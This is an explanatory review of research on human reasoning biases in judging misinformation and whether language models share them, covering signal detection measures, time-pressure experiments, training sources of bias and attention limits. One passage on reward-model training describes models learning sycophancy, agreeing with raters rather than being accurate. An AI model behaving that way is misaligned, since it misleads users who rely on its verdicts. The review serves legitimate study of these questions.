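# Do human-like reasoning biases limit how well language models recognise misinformation?

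## Two ways to misjudge a false claim

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Psychologists who study why people believe it usually show volunteers a mixture of true and false news headlines and ask which ones are accurate. Researchers now put similar questions to language models, which are trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Because these models learn from human writing, they may make the same systematic errors that people do.

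In late June 2016, unreliable websites in Africa and elsewhere published the story that Iceland was short of men and would pay immigrants $5,000 a month to marry Icelandic women. Snopes' *Iceland pays immigrants to marry Icelandic women* traced it to a barely readable blog post about the country's football win over England. Many men seem to have believed the story. Icelandic women reported a flood of friend requests from strangers abroad, and the Danish embassy in Egypt, which handles Icelandic affairs there, posted a denial. The psychologists Pennycook and Rand later showed the headline to some 800 Americans in *Lazy, not biased*, as an example of false news with no political slant.

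Why would anyone accept it? One possibility is that they hardly thought about it. Someone scrolling on a phone may take the story in without asking why a government would pay strangers to marry, although the question would be enough to raise a doubt. Psychologists speak of cognitive overload when a task demands more attention, memory or time than the judge has, so that judgement gets worse. But a reader can also have attention to spare and not spend it. Experiments on hurried people mostly create the shortage in order to learn about the neglect, and for machines the two could come apart: a system may have ample capacity and still answer at once. (The nearest counterpart in a model is its reasoning effort, the amount of intermediate text it generates before it answers.)

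A different reader accepts the story because of a cognitive bias, which is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good judgement, as opposed to random error. A judgement can be called biased only relative to such a standard. One reader may have seen the story on four pages in a week, so that it now feels familiar. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Another reader may already think European governments are foolishly generous and welcome one more proof. If the standard is that only evidence about Iceland should affect the verdict, both readers violate it, and they would err in the same direction next time.

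Readers can also misjudge a false claim because they don't know the relevant facts. In *Iceland not paying immigrants to marry country's women*, written for Africa Check, Gichuhi cited official figures of 183,920 men and 174,860 women in Iceland, which contradict the story's premise that women outnumber men. A reader who doesn't know this can think hard, have no stake in the answer, and still get it wrong.

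Pennycook and Rand gave much the same list in a 2021 review, whose highlights appear in MindBlog's *The psychology of fake news* (2021). They linked poor judgement of news to a lack of careful reasoning, a lack of relevant knowledge, and reliance on familiarity and source as rules of thumb. Different causes of misjudgement call for different remedies. More time helps a reader who was hurrying, and a population table helps one who didn't know the figures. Neither may help a biased reader, who may use the extra time to find reasons for what they already wanted to think.

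When someone calls a model's error "human-like", they may mean any of three things:

- **Same direction.** The model errs the way people do, say by accepting too many congenial falsehoods.
- **Same triggers.** The error appears and grows under the conditions that produce it in people, such as repetition, or a claim that suits one political side.
- **Same cause.** The process that produces the error is the same.

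Counting a model's mistakes can establish their direction. Identifying their triggers requires an experiment that varies the condition and holds the claims fixed, and identifying their cause requires evidence about what happens inside the model. Psychologists usually attribute people's tendency to believe familiar statements to fluency, meaning that a statement that is easy to process feels true. A model might favour repeated statements for a quite different reason, without anything that corresponds to a feeling of ease. Direction and triggers matter to someone who relies on the model's verdict, because a falsehood does the same harm whatever led the model to accept it. The cause matters when someone wants to fix the problem. Extra time corrects a human error that comes from haste, but this is no reason to expect it to correct a model's error that merely looks the same.

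### Telling poor discrimination from a lean

A count of accepted falsehoods mixes up how well a judge can tell true from false with how readily the judge says "true" to any claim. Signal detection theory separates the two. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues explain how to apply it to headlines in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*.

Let H be the share of true claims that the judge calls true, and F the share of false claims that the judge calls true. The function z converts a proportion to a standard normal score: z(0.5) is 0, larger proportions give positive scores and smaller ones negative scores. Then

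d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination, with 0 meaning chance. c measures response bias, with 0 meaning no lean, negative values a lean towards "true", and positive values a lean towards "false". One can picture each claim as giving the judge a strong or weak impression of truth. True claims form one bell curve along that scale and false claims form another. d′ is the distance between the two peaks, and c is the position of the judge's cut-off relative to the midpoint between them.

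Take a judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Since z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.30) = −0.524, d′ is 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37, and c is −½ × 0.318 = −0.16. The judge discriminates fairly well and leans slightly towards "true". Now suppose the share of accepted falsehoods rises to 40%. That can happen in at least two ways:

| Judge | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
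| Discriminates less well | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| Leans further towards "true" | 0.87 | 0.40 | 1.38 | −0.44 |

A researcher who tested only false claims would see the same result in the last two rows and could not tell a confused judge from a credulous one. The difference shows only on true claims, which the confused judge has begun to reject and the credulous judge accepts more often than before. A test of a person or a model therefore has to include true claims to show what has gone wrong.

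A judge who accepts every true claim has an H of 1, for which z is infinite, so d′ cannot be calculated directly. Researchers usually replace the 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of true claims, which gives 0.97 for 16 claims. When H is this high, d′ reflects the size of the test as much as the judge's skill.

An overall c can also hide a bias that depends on content. A partisan who accepts everything that flatters one side and rejects everything that flatters the other may have a c near zero. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) therefore split misjudgement into three parts: sensitivity to truth, an overall threshold, and "myside bias", the tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views over claims that do not. One can look for myside bias by calculating c separately for these two kinds of claim and comparing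 the results.

Response bias is not always a cognitive bias either. Most experiments use equal numbers of true and false headlines, but false news makes up a much smaller part of what people ordinarily read. Someone who leans towards "true" outside the laboratory may simply have a fair idea of how rare false news is. A low d′ also does not show why someone has trouble telling true claims from false ones, because haste and ignorance both lower it.

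Finally, the formulas need every claim to be labelled true or false, and some misinformation doesn't fit either label. *The Psychology of Falsehood* (Nandi, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a headline about a doctor who died after a second dose of vaccine. The headline was factually correct, but it left out the cause of death and encouraged false beliefs about vaccines. The experiments below mostly avoid such cases.

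### What haste does to human judges

Two accounts of why people believe false political news have competed for about a decade. Both start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). On what its supporters call the classical account, intuition makes the mistake and deliberation corrects it, so people believe false news when they fail to think. On the rival account, called "motivated System 2 reasoning", people deliberate to defend their political identity. Good reasoners should then be better at convincing themselves of false claims that suit their politics, and more thought should make partisans more partisan.

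Pennycook and Rand tested the accounts in two studies with a total of 3,446 people. They measured the habit of deliberating with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People with higher scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.22, whether or not the headlines suited their politics. In the first study, Clinton supporters with higher scores believed pro-Democrat falsehoods less, with a correlation of −0.25. For Trump supporters and pro-Republican falsehoods, the correlation was −0.08, too close to zero to mean much. Under the rival account, both correlations should be positive.

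Many invented stories are so implausible that even a motivated reasoner would struggle to justify believing them. In *Beyond "fake news"*, Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021) therefore added headlines that reported real events with a heavy partisan slant. Among 1,973 Americans, they again found no sign that analytic thinkers were more inclined to accept misleading headlines from their own side.

These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation between people. They also don't show what deliberation itself does, because reflective people may differ from others in what they read and know. Isolating its effect requires an experiment in which the same people deliberate less and then more.

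Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, recruited 1,012 Americans online and showed each of them 16 headlines that had appeared on social media. Half were true and half false, and half were favourable to each party. About 600 participants answered twice. They had seven seconds for the first answer, the average time people in an earlier test took just to read a headline, and had to remember a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid while they judged. They then saw the same headline again, without the deadline or the dots, and could change their answer. The other 400 or so answered only once, also without either constraint.

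The accounts make different predictions. If deliberation corrects intuition, people should believe false headlines less the second time, whichever party the headlines favour, and should believe true ones at least as much as before. If people use deliberation to defend their partisan beliefs, their belief should rise for headlines that favour their party and fall for the others, whether or not the headlines are true.

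Bago and colleagues' results fitted the corrective account. Between first and final answers, the gap between true and false headlines widened by 0.36 in the log-odds units of their statistical model (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.52), because people came to doubt the false ones. The gap between congenial and uncongenial headlines changed by 0.004 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.17), so people favoured their own side's headlines about as much after thinking as before. In a preliminary test with 623 other people and non-political headlines, the gap between true and false widened by 0.47.

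Compared with the group that answered once, at leisure, people giving hurried first answers showed more belief in false headlines of both political leanings and less belief in true headlines that went against their own party. Haste can therefore make people dismiss inconvenient truths as well as accept falsehoods.

By the formulas above, if F falls and H stays the same, d′ rises and c rises by half as much. For the within-person result, this means that people who stopped believing falsehoods but went on believing truths became more discerning and also a little more sceptical overall. By the same arithmetic, the first, hurried answers in the experiment showed poorer discrimination and an extra lean towards "true".

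Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, measured discrimination and response bias separately and found that time pressure worsened only discrimination. Their 760 participants, Democrats and Republicans in the United States, each judged 32 headlines, half of them true. One group had no time limit. The other had six seconds per headline, slightly less than the typical response time of 6.9 seconds in a pilot, and no memory task. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. Discrimination fell from 1.44 to 1.17 on a scale much like that of d′. Both groups leaned towards "false", and their response bias differed by only 0.05, with an interval that included zero. (A lean towards "false" has a negative score here, the reverse of c.) Under pressure people accepted fewer of the true headlines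 and more of the false ones, by about the same amount.

The drop of 3.1 percentage points amounts to one headline in 32. People with unlimited time got 27.3% of the headlines wrong and hurried people got 30.4% wrong, so the unhurried group still made about nine-tenths as many errors as the hurried group. That ratio is a rough guide, because a six-second limit is mild pressure and people with unlimited time may not have used it. Even so, time pressure explains only a small part of why people in this experiment misjudged the news.

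Two experiments from 2026 help to show which kind of shortage matters. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent 110 students three fresh news items a day by phone for two weeks. A language model had rewritten some of the items to include falsehoods. For a random half of the items, the text vanished after seven seconds, though the students could take as long as they liked to answer. With the limit, they rated false items 0.22 points more accurate on a five-point scale, while their ratings of true items did not change reliably. The gap between their ratings of true and false items, about one point, shrank by a quarter. Bago and colleagues also found that haste makes false news seem more accurate and has little effect on how people judge true news. Here, limiting reading time was enough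 to produce that pattern.

A burden on memory seems to have less effect. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, asked 634 people at Chilean universities to judge 32 headlines about COVID-19, and to keep a five-digit number in mind for half of them. Recall of the numbers suffered and answers took longer, which shows that the task was a burden, but participants did not accept more false headlines because of it. Perhaps they made up for the load by taking more time, which they were free to do. They also took part in late 2023, after more than three years of news about COVID-19, and may have remembered which claims were true without having to work it out. Still, the result suggests that the deadline rather than the dots caused most of the effect in the 2020 experiment.

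### What partisans do with time to think

The corrective account mostly holds up, but "lazy, not biased" overstates the findings. Batailler and colleagues reanalysed Pennycook and Rand's data by computing d′ and c. Reflective people had a higher d′, as Pennycook and Rand had said. But people also set a lower bar for headlines that suited their politics, as measured by c, and reflective people did this as much as anyone. Laziness affected d′ while partisanship affected c, so a test that treated them as competing explanations was bound to miss that both were present. Reflective people were also somewhat more inclined to call any headline false, so part of their success against false news came from general suspicion.

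The 2022 experiment by Sultan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A good political fit between headline and reader shifted people's answers towards "true" by 0.21, and the time limit changed that shift by 0.00. The shift was much larger for headlines that people said they had seen before, at 1.50 without the limit. The limit reduced it by 0.17, so people with more time relied on familiarity slightly more. Since the experimenters did not control who had seen what, familiarity may stand in for other things, such as having read a reliable report of the same event. However, familiarity was also associated with poorer discrimination between true and false headlines, which is hard to reconcile with it being mostly a sign of knowledge.

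The largest dataset complicates the corrective account. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people from 31 American experiments. Analytic thinking was associated with much better discrimination, but also with a stronger bias towards politically congenial headlines, as defenders of motivated reasoning had argued. Batailler and colleagues had found no link between analytic thinking and this bias in their smaller dataset. In the 2022 experiment the link was weak, and the evidence for it was clear only in the group without a time limit.

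This is probably consistent with the 2020 experiment, in which time to think did not change partisanship. The pooled studies compare people who habitually think analytically with people who do not, whereas Bago and colleagues gave the same people a few more seconds. Practised reasoners may have built up arguments for their political views that nobody could develop while judging one headline. On present evidence, neither extra time nor a reflective habit removes the partisan lean. A little more time makes people more accurate and no more partisan, while a reflective habit makes them more accurate and possibly somewhat more partisan.

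Averaged over all 31 experiments in the pooled data, people had no overall lean, judging 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones correctly. Individual experiments leaned either way, so there is no single human bias to compare a model with. A model's c may differ from that of one human sample only because the headlines differ, so a fair comparison needs people and the model to judge the same claims.

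### Which errors would go, and which could stay

A judge who resembled these participants but faced no time pressure should avoid the extra errors that haste produces, chiefly accepting falsehoods that a second look would expose. The Iceland story is one such falsehood, because anyone who stops to think can notice that it is odd. In the experiments, the gain from extra time is repeatable but modest.

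Whether reflection helps also depends on how plausible the false claim is. Pennycook and Rand compared individual headlines and found that reflective people were less inclined than others to believe implausible ones and more inclined to believe plausible ones. This helped them judge accurately because most of the implausible headlines were false and most of the plausible ones were true. Reflection would not help against a false claim that someone had carefully made plausible, and could even make people more likely to believe it.

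The partisan lean could remain in full, since neither imposing nor removing a time limit has shifted it in these experiments. The pull of familiarity could also remain, as it was if anything slightly stronger in people who had time. Each bias shifts c, either for all claims or only for some, so a judge may have excellent discrimination and still have a marked lean. Such a judge's average accuracy could look reassuring even if the errors were concentrated on one side of politics or on the most widely repeated falsehoods.

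More time wouldn't supply missing knowledge either. A reader in Lagos or Ohio who doesn't know how many men live in Iceland can't find out by thinking longer. A language model trained on population tables may do much better than people here because it has learned the figure, not because it is more patient. Its success therefore doesn't show how it would treat a false claim that its training text repeated often and never corrected.

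## How a model without human limits can acquire human biases

Psychologists often trace human biases to a shortage of time, attention or mental capacity. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this idea into a method. A rule of thumb has a benefit, which is the value of the judgement it leads to, and a cost, which is the time and effort it uses up. The best rule h* for a mind with limited resources maximises the expected difference between them:

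h* = argmax over h of { E[value of the result of h] − E[cost of using h] }

When thinking takes effort, the best rule may be a crude one that errs in a predictable direction. Someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 may take the second because all its payoffs exceed $5, without looking at the other five. They may miss a better gamble, but they save effort. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that excessive fear of flying has a similar explanation, in which people with limited attention concentrate on the outcomes that matter most, such as a crash, and this distorts their sense of the risk.

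Language models do not share these limits, at least not in the same form. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) pointed out that people have one lifetime to learn in, one brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy its contents into another. GPT-3 had learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person more than 5,000 years to speak aloud. Griffiths concluded that machines without human limits might lack traits that we associate with human intelligence, such as learning from few examples. The same reasoning seems to extend to biases. If a human limit produces a bias, a machine without that limit shouldn't have it.

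A bias can outlast the limits that produced it, so a model can acquire the bias without sharing those limits. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution and learning have largely determined which rules people use, so people may apply a crude rule even when they have plenty of time. The habit then shows in their writing, where a model can learn it. Such limits may not explain every human bias. Lieder and Griffiths attribute some, including the gambler's fallacy, to differences between laboratory tasks and the environments that people are adapted to.

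### Copying what people write

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that came next in the text more probable. This rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is accurate. If people discussing rumours online usually accept the ones that flatter their side, a model that predicts their posts well will have learned that pattern and can reproduce it when a user asks about a rumour.

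In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily models copy human choices. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would take 12 over 11, so the choice is no evidence of which currency people like. GPT-4o nevertheless treated it as a preference for Tenits in every answer, and both models then favoured Tenits in their own choices.

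In another experiment, the models read about people who could accept or refuse bets on a coin toss. When most people had refused a bet to lose $4 or win $6, Qwen typically refused it too, although the bet is a good one. When most people had accepted even a bet to lose $6 or win $6, Qwen did too. GPT-4o shifted in the same direction, but less. Whether the models read about 10,583 people or 43 made almost no difference.

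Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models real scientific abstracts about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.04 times as heavily after one that reported hardly any. The prompt instructed the model to answer using only the information provided, so part of this effect may come from the model following that instruction.

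These experiments test copying from a prompt, which may work differently from learning during training. One result also counts against a simple version of the imitation explanation. With no abstract in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 1.09 for loss aversion. An agent that accepts every favourable bet and declines the even one would score 1.10, so GPT-4o showed essentially no bias. Its training text almost certainly contained many descriptions of loss aversion, so exposure to descriptions of a bias is evidently not enough to instil it.

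### Counting copies as evidence

A model could also acquire a bias from text written entirely by unbiased people. Each occurrence of a sentence in the training text makes the model more likely to reproduce it. If a hundred websites rewrite one blog post, training pushes the model towards the post's claims a hundred times, although they come from one source. Developers filter out many exact duplicates, but rewritten copies are harder to detect.

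Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, built a theory around this weakness. The term "metacognitive myopia" comes from research on people, who often use the information in front of them quite accurately but hardly consider where it came from or whether it is valid. Metacognition here means monitoring one's own processing and correcting it when something is wrong, and Scholten and colleagues argue that language models can do neither. Their theory explains biases "independent of capacity limitations", in people as well as in models. If the theory is right, models can have these biases despite their greater capacity, because a lack of capacity does not cause them.

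The theory predicts that models will make five kinds of error: giving weight to unreliable sources, treating repetition as support, ignoring how a sample was selected, favouring whatever has the most text written about it, and confusing trends within groups with trends across them. Answers on programming forums, for example, are a selected sample because people who don't know the answer stay silent. A model trained on these forums therefore learns that questions get answers and seldom learns to reply "I don't know".

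Scholten and colleagues illustrate how repetition can mislead by imagining three collections of text about whether a government should raise or cut military spending. Some arguments appear in all three collections and others in only one.

| | For raising | Against raising | For cutting | Against cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each argument counted once | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Each appearance counted | 12 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

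The arguments favour a cut if each is counted once, but an increase if every repetition is counted. Similarly, if many sites repeat a false claim and a few sites each refute it with a different argument, counting every appearance could favour the false claim, even though counting each argument once would favour the refutations.

Parts of this theory go too far. Scholten and colleagues hold that a model treats all its training text as true by default, but a model will predict that text better if it learns which kinds of site print the story about Icelandic brides and which kinds debunk it. Self-monitoring is not entirely absent either. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the research, describes models' sensitivity to whether their own answers are right as generally weak to moderate. It is more plausible that models discount repeated or unreliable text too little than that they cannot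 discount it at all.

### Learning from human approval

After pretraining, developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. If raters favour answers that agree with them, the language model learns to agree, which is one source of sycophancy. A rater with no time to check a claim may also favour the version that sounds right, and the language model learns from that preference however much computing power it has.

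Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, also blame biased text and biased raters, and add model architecture as a third cause. Most language models process text from left to right, so each token can draw only on earlier ones. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that this makes a bias towards early information mathematically unavoidable. Their theorem shows only that, for some inputs, changing the order changes the output. Any model that distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" meets that condition, whether or not it favours what comes first. Architecture may well contribute to order effects, but this proof does not show that it must produce the human bias towards early information.

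### What the broad surveys measured

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases that often come up in writing about management. For each bias they wrote a neutral question and a matching one with an element that should trigger the bias. GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 managerial situations, with five variations of each, giving 1,000 tests per bias. In one test, the model had to say what share of a budget a marketing manager should allocate to promoting a new service. The version with the trigger began with a question about whether the manager intended to allocate more than 87%. If this pulls the answer towards 87%, the model shows anchoring, the undue influence of a number seen first.

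Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models. This shows that the biases are widespread, though possibly no single model had all of them.

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, using 220 scenarios that psychologists helped to write. It collected more than 2.8 million responses and reported that between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers fitted the bias under test. Larger models tended to show less bias. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, but made models more likely to attribute people's behaviour to their character.

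These percentages are hard to interpret because they count answers that fit a bias without subtracting those given to a matched neutral question. One illustrative scenario offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. A model that chose at random would pick the worse surgeon half the time, and each of those choices would count as framing bias. The 2024 survey avoids this problem by using paired questions.

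Newer models still show these biases. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested eight frontier models and found that a biased message from the user earlier in the conversation increased bias in six of them. However, models often suppressed the bias when the message stated it openly. A model may therefore resist a bias it recognises from a textbook but still follow the same bias when it is implicit in a user's reasoning.

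All three studies mainly examine judgements and decisions about subjects such as budgets and surgeons. They make it plausible that models would also be biased when judging news claims, but they don't measure that bias.

### Where in training the biases arise

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and suitable responses. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction data that developers had used for each. They trained each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models trained on the same instruction data should have similar bias scores if that data is the main source of the biases, while models with the same pretrained origin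 should have similar scores if pretraining is the main source.

The profiles grouped mainly by the pretrained model they came from. On a clustering scale from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in models built on Llama 2 and Mistral. So pretraining mattered more than instruction data, but even 0.104 is low enough that the groups were far from distinct. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the pretraining text was responsible.

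Saying that pretraining "planted" the biases is also an interpretation, since some were barely visible before instruction tuning. One test measured how much a believable conclusion affects judgements of logically invalid arguments, on a scale from −1 to 1. OLMo's score rose from 0.00 to 0.53 with its original instruction tuning, and T5's rose from 0.03 to 0.39. With valid arguments, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32, the opposite of the human bias. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent tendency which later training brings out. The models' opposite changes on valid arguments fit that idea, but a latent tendency is difficult to distinguish from a readiness to acquire the bias later.

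*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found a larger role for later training. It followed a newer model, Olmo-3-7B, through its published training stages. The proportion of biased responses was 17.8% after pretraining and roughly doubled with instruction tuning. It kept rising when developers trained the model on preferred answers and then on problems with checkable solutions. Most of the growth was in what the study calls shallow bias, while deep bias stayed close to its pretrained level throughout.

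Pretrained and finished models differ more sharply in biases that depend on a cue in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never followed such cues. The internal pattern that makes finished models follow them was already faintly present in pretrained models, and later training made it three to five times stronger.

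Even a bias that seems to come from human approval may come from pretraining, because developers build reward models from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences between the values favoured by Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to the pretrained models they were built from. On the present evidence, many of these tendencies come from pretraining, and later training determines how strongly they show. Replacing only the human raters would therefore probably leave some of the bias in place.

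### Errors that people do not make

Many of the mistakes models make on psychologists' puzzles differ from those people typically make. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve classic tasks, ten times each, and sorted the wrong answers by whether they matched the typical human error. GPT-3.5 was wrong in 66% of cases and GPT-4 in 19%, and the share of errors that were human-like was about a third for GPT-3.5 and a fifth for GPT-4. The other errors were mostly different kinds of faulty logic, and sometimes a model reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer. Models also answered the same question differently across attempts, which looks more like random error than bias.

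These models are now old, and the mix of errors has changed as models have improved. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe earlier work by Hagendorff and colleagues on a series of OpenAI models. The smaller models mostly gave odd answers, larger ones gave the intuitive wrong answers that people give, and GPT-4 was overwhelmingly correct. Human-like errors on these puzzles appeared and then became rare as the models improved, so a finding about one generation may not hold for the next.

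Models can also err in the opposite direction from people, as OLMo did with valid arguments. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) notes that research has not always distinguished this reversed bias from an absence of bias. The distinction matters because correcting for the human bias would make a reversed one worse.

### Tests borrowed from psychology

A model's training text may have included the classic puzzles and their solutions. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare this to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, perhaps because the tutor reuses questions and the student has memorised the answers. Similarly, a model that gives the correct answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, five cents, may be recalling it. Memorisation can also make a model appear biased, since many texts that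 discuss these puzzles report the typical wrong answer.

New scenarios, like those in the 2024 survey, make recitation less likely, but a question with a trigger still contains words that the neutral question lacks, and models may change their answers after many kinds of small edits. The model in the budget test might also reasonably treat the 87% as a hint about what the user has in mind. To attribute the shift to anchoring, an experimenter would need to show that it is larger than the shift caused by irrelevant edits of similar length.

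Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, looked for the bias inside the model by comparing its internal activity under prompts that encouraged a rule of thumb and prompts that discouraged it. They could tell the two kinds of activity apart with 97.8% accuracy, but they may have been detecting the difference in instructions. They got better evidence by altering the activity along the direction that separated the two, which reduced the share of biased responses by 26–32%. The bias therefore seems to depend partly on something stable inside the model, although most of the biased responses remained.

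Grzankowski and colleagues also warn against drawing broad conclusions from a failed test. People who misjudge the probability of two events occurring together can still reason about probability in other settings. Models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry" largely because they receive the word in chunks rather than letters. Similarly, one wrong verdict on a headline is weak evidence of why a model went wrong. A consistent shift across many claims and several wordings would be much stronger evidence of a bias.

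## Whether language models are free from overload

Comparing people with models in this way assumes that models have capacity to spare, which is about half right. If they do, they should not make the errors that haste and distraction cause in people, and it would be easier to attribute any remaining systematic errors to bias.

### Human limits and model limits

A model doesn't get tired. It judges the ten-thousandth headline of the day with the same parameters as the first. It is never in a hurry, and nothing in it corresponds to a reader's mind wandering. However, the people who run a model can create similar conditions. A cap on the length of its output works much like a deadline. If someone pastes a thousand headlines into a single conversation, the model processes the earlier ones along with each new one, which may make its later verdicts worse.

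Models also have limits of their own, including the context window, which is the amount of text a model can consider when it produces an answer. *CypherTurn* (2026) lists windows of about a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and 200,000 for GLM-5. A million tokens is about the length of several long novels, so few fact-checking tasks will exceed the largest windows.

Language models are also limited by computation. A typical model passes every token through the same number of layers, whether the next word completes a proverb or gives the verdict on a disputed claim. A longer text gives each layer more earlier tokens to process, but the number of successive steps stays the same. The model can take more steps on a hard question only by writing more before it answers, which is why reasoning effort matters.

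The limit that matters most here is probably attention. In a model, attention is a calculation. For each new token, the model gives every token j in the text so far a score z, and converts the scores into weights:

α_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z)

The weights add up to 1, so whatever one passage gains, the others lose.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, worked out what this means for one useful document among many useless ones. Suppose the useful document scores 9, a piece of meaningless filler scores 1, and a document that is on topic but lacks the answer scores 8. Among 100 pieces of filler, the useful document receives 1/(1 + 100e⁻⁸), or 97% of the attention. If documents of this last kind replace ten pieces of filler, its share falls to 1/(1 + 90e⁻⁸ + 10e⁻¹), or 21%. If they replace all 100, its share is under 3%, so most of the loss comes from the first ten.

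This is a simplification, because real models run many such calculations side by side, but accuracy followed a similar curve in the experiments. Gao and colleagues gave models questions with 128,000 tokens of text and varied the proportion of on-topic but useless passages. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total loss in accuracy came with the first 10% of such passages. Filtering them out helped mainly because it made the text shorter. Apart from this effect, removing them improved accuracy substantially only when almost none were left.

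### Changing only the presentation

Extraneous load is demand created by how a task is presented rather than by the task's own difficulty. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) introduces CogLoadBench, a test of this load that keeps a problem fixed and varies its presentation.

There are three types of problem. In contextual problems, the model reads about a chain of five steps, in which the sediment Wesalu becomes Wigaha, Wigaha becomes Huna and so on, and must work out what the last substance originally came from. Mathematics problems are arithmetic word problems about someone who gives away some tarts and gets others back. In analogies, the model is given pairs of codes that follow a hidden rule, such as adding an exclamation mark at the front, and must apply the rule to a new code. Most prompts include the target problem among several others of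 the same type and repeat its question at the end.

Gupta and colleagues changed one of five features at a time, with 200 problems per family for each feature. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change in presentation | Contextual | Mathematics | Analogies |
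|---|---|---|---|
| 50 problems in the prompt instead of 1 (20 for analogies) | −14.7 | −14.0 | −37.2 |
| Other problems resemble the target more closely | +4.0 | −8.1 | −31.3 |
| Secondary task added (range over three tasks) | −1.3 to −2.9 | +0.2 to −6.1 | −4.2 to −6.5 |
| Steps shuffled across problems | −14.2 | −34.4 | −31.2 |
| Something left for the model to infer | −36.9 | −7.9 | −11.3 |

The amount of text is not the only thing that lowers accuracy. Shuffling the lines added no text, and they kept labels showing which problem they belonged to, yet accuracy in mathematics fell from 89.5% to 55.1%. In the contextual problems, replacing the name of one substance with "the latter" cut accuracy from 91.3% to 54.4%.

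The secondary tasks were to remember three words, count how often "the" appeared, or multiply 34 by 26. They usually lowered scores by a few points, but some odd results don't show in the averages. On average, the memory task seems to have had no effect on mathematics, because Llama's gain of 14.5 points offset losses of 1 to 6 points in four other models.

Larger size helped with some features but not others. Shuffling lowered the smallest Qwen model's score on contextual problems by 27.5 points and the largest model's by only 3, but the largest still lost 33 points in mathematics.

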